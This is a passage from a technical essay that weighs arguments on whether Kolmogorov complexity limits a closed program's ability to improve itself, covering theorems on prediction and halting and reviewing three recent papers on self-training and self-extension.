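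McCabe, who replied to the claim about Turing machines with the correct theorem, added that K "isn't really what we care about". He argued that a billion PCs probably have a K within a few orders of magnitude of one PC's, but are far more useful. His estimate is right if the PCs are identical, because a billion of them take at most 38 bits more to describe than one, plus a constant. If we include the different files on each PC, the total could be close to a billion times as high. K doesn't measure how much the PCs can compute in either case.

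McCabe also called the issue moot because the input to any real device is hugely complex. Such input does remove the limit on K. A camera that records a million bits of random noise per second would double the allowance for our p in one second. But the noise wouldn't make p better at anything, so a large input term isn't evidence of self-improvement either.

### The proof by contradiction

Another argument on Mahoney's list is that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that smart. Yampolskiy turns this idea into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R can't solve a certain problem, but it changes its source code and the new version can. The change could count as part of the process of solving the problem, so R could solve it after all, which contradicts the assumption.

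The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. If R's abilities include everything its later versions will do, R could solve the problem from the start, and the assumption is false. If they include only what R can do before changing itself, there is no contradiction.

The proof doesn't use complexity, and it doesn't depend on whether R receives input. It would therefore also show that nobody can learn to solve a problem by reading a book, since the reading could count as part of the solution.

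A statement close to Yampolskiy's conclusion is true. If a closed p prints q, then anyone who has p can eventually get every answer that q would give. But this may take much longer than getting the answers from q directly, as it does with the self-play chess program and the network it trains. Yampolskiy himself counts solving the same problems faster as a form of improvement.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky had already dismissed the idea that a system must be as smart as whatever it builds. He compared it to concluding that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

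### Does a better predictor have to be more complex?

The Twitter user @atroyn stated the premise that Mahoney's argument needs. As quoted in *Contra Anton*, he defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. He argues that a more intelligent program expresses more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself. To improve itself, a program p₁ would have to print a more complex program p₂, which he considers impossible.

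He defends the premise by arguing that no simpler program can predict as well as p₁, because the complexity of p₁ was supposed to be the minimum for that level of intelligence. But K(p₁) depends on the exact text of p₁, and the behavioural complexity B(p₁) depends on its exact predictions. Neither is the length of the shortest program that predicts equally well. Two programs can make different mistakes and still have the same success rate, and one may be far simpler than the other.

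Suppose p has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits, but some program of 200,000 bits predicts just as well. A better predictor could then have any complexity from about 200,000 bits up, and the inequality allows p to print successors of up to 1,001,000 bits. One commenter describes a program that bases its predictions on several megabytes of incorrect data. Deleting three megabytes of such data could lower the program's complexity by up to 24 million bits and improve its predictions.

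Other comments suggest a more charitable reading, in which p₁ is already the shortest program at its level. Any better predictor must then be at least as long as p₁. If p₁ is closed, its successor can be a better predictor only if its complexity is within about a constant of p₁'s. This limits improvement but doesn't rule it out, because the inequality doesn't bound how much better a predictor can get with 1,000 more bits. As another commenter points out, the first program in a line is written by people and is unlikely to be the shortest at its level.

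The post's main reply is that excellent predictors can be simple. An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates these probabilities by a fixed rule as it makes observations. Its hypotheses can be programs, each with a weight that halves for every additional bit of length, as in Solomonoff's theory of induction. A short program can specify these weights and a method for approximating them. A flawed reasoner can be far more complex, because a description of its behaviour has to include how it goes wrong in each case.

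This refutes the premise when time is unlimited. But a good approximation to the ideal reasoner would be too slow to use, like the short program that plays perfect chess by searching every continuation. With limited time, a better predictor may well need a longer program. In that case, though, we have to use time-bounded complexity, which can rise a great deal without any input if p computes for long enough.

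Yampolskiy uses the same premise in passing when he asks whether a system can invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". But he also hypothesizes that, if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems will reach it and then shorten their code to run faster, until they find the smallest program with that ability. At that stage, the programs would get shorter without becoming less intelligent, which doesn't fit the premise.

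### Abilities that require complexity

The premise is true for some abilities. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that a program must be highly complex if it can eventually learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. A commenter under *Contra Anton* cites this theorem. Mahoney cites the same paper in an email about the simplest possible self-improving system, and guesses that the system's minimum complexity might be that of the hardware or programming language, plus some model of the environment.

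We can prove the main point by constructing a sequence that a given predictor can't learn. Let q be a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. A fixed routine can run q at every step and print the opposite of its guess. The resulting sequence has complexity at most K(q) plus a constant, and q gets every bit wrong. So q can't learn all sequences up to that complexity.

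Yudkowsky discusses a similar bound for the halting problem. Let q be a program that predicts whether other programs halt. Using Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program that runs q on its own text, then runs forever if q predicts that it will halt and halts if q predicts that it will run forever. The shortest such program has length at most K(q) plus a constant, so q can't be right about every program up to that length.

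Both bounds apply to our example. If a closed program p of a million bits prints a successor q, K(q) is at most 1,001,000 bits. There is then a sequence with a complexity of at most 1,002,000 bits that q can't learn, and a program of at most 1,002,000 bits whose halting q can't correctly predict. Over a million generations, these limits rise by only 28 bits.

Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system can't become more complex, but says this doesn't imply a limit on self-improvement. A program needs a certain complexity to solve the halting problem for all programs up to a certain size, but having that complexity doesn't give it the ability. He notes that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would also raise a program's complexity.

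Real programs are probably far below the limit. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states (a measure of how many rules it has) could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. A program that starts so far below the limit could get much better at such problems without becoming more complex. He concedes that a self-improving mind without sensory input shouldn't be able to solve the "busy beaver" problem for machines with 100 states, which means finding the longest that a halting machine of that size can run.

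His version of the inequality is a little too strong. He describes K as provably constant for closed systems, but it can fall by a large amount or rise by as much as K(t) plus a constant. The error doesn't affect his objection.

Yudkowsky also shows why it matters which object we measure. Suppose a 400-bit program simulates a universe in which an enormous civilization develops. As with the Earth and the universe, singling out one enormous mind in that civilization takes far more bits than specifying the whole simulation. He asks which would be more powerful, the "complex" mind or the "simple" civilization it belongs to.

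### Facts that a program has to observe

The best defence of the limit is that some facts about the world don't follow from what a program already contains, so it has to observe them. If someone flips a coin in another room, p can't work out which side came up, and neither can a more intelligent successor that p writes. This defence doesn't require a link between K and intelligence.

Let y be a record of the outside world. For a closed line,

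K(y|pₜ) ≥ K(y|p₀) − K(t) − constant

If y consists of 10,000 coin flips made after p₀ was finished, the millionth generation almost certainly still lacks nearly 9,000 bits of it. The difference of about 1,000 bits is mostly our allowance for the constant. More computing time doesn't help, because the inequality holds for any amount of time.

Yudkowsky agrees that looking at the stars can tell you where in the universe you are, but he argues that it won't teach you much mathematics. A closed program with unlimited memory could write out every possible observation up to some length, together with its own reaction to each. If it would recognize a proof on seeing it, it could find the proof without looking at the sky. A light in the sky that flashed correct answers to halting problems would be an exception, but the program would have to trust the light without being able to check it.

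This argument also works only if the program has unlimited time. There are 2^1,000 possible observations of 1,000 bits, far too many to write out. A program that has to finish this year may therefore benefit greatly from receiving a 1,000-bit proof, even if the proof adds almost nothing to K.

The need for observation limits what a successor can know before it receives any input, but not how well it uses that input. In @atroyn's definition, intelligence is the ability to predict from the available information, so a program can become more intelligent without containing any new facts. For example, p could write a successor that draws better conclusions from the same measurements, or reads a thousand times as many. Given more time, p could also draw new conclusions from the data it already has.

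A closed program could design a better telescope, but it couldn't report what the telescope would see unless its existing information already determined the answer.

### Three recent models

Three recent papers reach different conclusions about self-improvement, partly because they measure different quantities. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that a model can't improve just by imitating its own output. *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) describes an agent whose "internal complexity" grows without limit. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed, closed architecture can keep producing new information.

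| Paper | Main measure | Source of new bits | Link to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenil and colleagues | Information about an unknown mechanism | Observations and experiments | A change must pass an independent test |
| Ando | Size of an agent's context | Random draws | None |
| Hegelich and colleagues | K of the whole history | The environment and other agents | Open-ended intelligence requires lasting novelty |

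#### Imitation and outside tests

An earlier version of Zenil's argument made a stronger claim. In July, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reported Zenil's claim that self-training needs either "symbolic model synthesis" or a stream of outside signals that never dwindles to nothing. The current version of Zenil's argument corrects the condition on outside signals.

In its simple model, each generation mixes some outside data with the output of the previous generation. Suppose the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After t generations, only 1/(t + 1) of the original error remains, even though the outside share shrinks towards zero. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error remains forever. Eliminating the error therefore depends on the total amount of correction and doesn't require a minimum share per generation.

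A model trained to imitate its own output, without any outside data or test, does best by staying the same, and random sampling can make it worse. If each generation learns only the frequencies in 1,000 samples from the previous one, the expected diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ) falls by 0.1% per generation. After 1,000 generations, about 37% remains. This problem comes from using imitation as the training method, not from a limit on K.

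Zenil and colleagues accept that processing data can't add information about an unknown mechanism. But they say that this law only "sets a ceiling" and doesn't identify which method to use. Their example is a row of cells containing a single 1. If there are 1,024 cells, the row contains 10 bits of information about the position of the 1. A learner that has time to inspect only half of the cells gets 5.5 bits on average. With more time, it can get all 10 from the same row. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy also depend on how much a learner can do with fixed data.

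In the paper, "symbolic model synthesis" means building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. A neural network that does this counts too, so the paper doesn't rule out self-improvement by neural networks. The test can be an experiment, a proof checker or the rules of a game, and these contribute very different amounts of information. A closed proof checker adds at most the information needed to specify the checker and the number of rounds, however often a program consults it, while experiments can keep supplying new information. A program with a good checker could therefore get better at mathematics for a long time without learning anything new about the physical world.

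The researchers also tested whether language models resemble Solomonoff's ideal reasoner. If a mixture of predictors gives a simple frequency-counting method a weight of 0.10, the mixture needs at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits more than that method to encode any sequence. None of the 26 models tested, which had 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, stayed within this limit. Over 24 symbols, the best model needed 4.5 bits more than the simple method, and the median model needed 36.5 more. A short program can specify an excellent predictor, but ordinary training didn't produce one in these tests.

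#### A context that keeps growing

Ando's agent repeatedly adds its own output to its context, the material it reads before producing the next output. His theorem assigns each output an information score. It assumes that once the context's size exceeds a threshold Γ, every score also exceeds Γ, and that each step enlarges the context by at least δ times the score. The context then grows by at least δΓ per step, so the conclusion that it grows without limit follows almost immediately from the assumptions.

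The context could grow forever while its Kolmogorov complexity rose only like the logarithm of its length. One of Ando's suggested scores would allow this, because it is the number of bits that a compression program saves on the output, and a long run of zeros scores very high. Ando's claim that this score is at least 1 for every non-empty string can't be true, because there are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless compressor can shorten them all.

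New bits enter the model through random draws. In a small experiment with the language model Llama-3-8B, random sampling added about 22 tokens per round, and the context reached 218 tokens after ten rounds. When the model always chose the most probable token, the context levelled off at nine tokens. But if the random numbers came from a generator with a 64-bit seed, the ten rounds of sampling added at most 64 + 8 = 72 bits of algorithmic information plus a constant, given the model, the code and the starting text.

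Growth doesn't require randomness either, since a program can add a zero to its context each round. Neither the theorem nor the experiment measures whether the agent gets better at a task.

#### The complexity of a whole history

Hegelich and colleagues measure the complexity of the entire history from the first system to the nth, because a successor can be simpler than its predecessor. They use K throughout, and for a fixed deterministic system they prove that

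K(history) ≤ K(starting system) + 2 log₂ n + constant

This is the generation-number bound with a different code for n, one that uses about 40 bits instead of 28 when n is a million. The bound covers the whole history of programs because the same routine can print every one of them.

They then assume that each successor adds at least c bits to the complexity of the history. That complexity would eventually exceed the logarithmic bound, so a fixed closed system can't satisfy the assumption. For our p with c = 1, the contradiction would arise after about 1,020 generations.

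The proof is sound, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. In a closed line, a fixed routine can run the latest program to get the next one, so each successor adds only a constant number of bits to the history before it. Assuming that every successor adds more than this is nearly the same as assuming that the line isn't closed.

The paper supports the assumption partly by noting that a successor settles a question that its predecessor's axioms leave open. But a short rule can determine the answer. In the line of theorem provers, every machine adds a statement that its parent can't prove, yet given the first machine, the whole history up to the millionth takes only 28 bits plus a constant to specify. These machines keep getting better at proving theorems without the novelty that the assumption requires. A program that stored enough new coin flips in every generation would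 almost certainly satisfy the assumption without becoming more intelligent.

Hegelich and colleagues propose that agents can keep developing by exchanging information and storing it in an unlimited external memory. They acknowledge that a group of fixed agents is a fixed system. The memory allows the group to avoid repeating earlier states, but a blank memory contains no information. If the agents are closed and deterministic, their programs and the number of steps determine everything they write to it.

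An agent can still learn something new from another agent. But a closed agent with a complexity of a million bits can supply only about a million bits, plus a constant and the bits needed to specify the generation number, however long the two communicate. To keep adding new bits after that, they need the outside world or a source of random bits.
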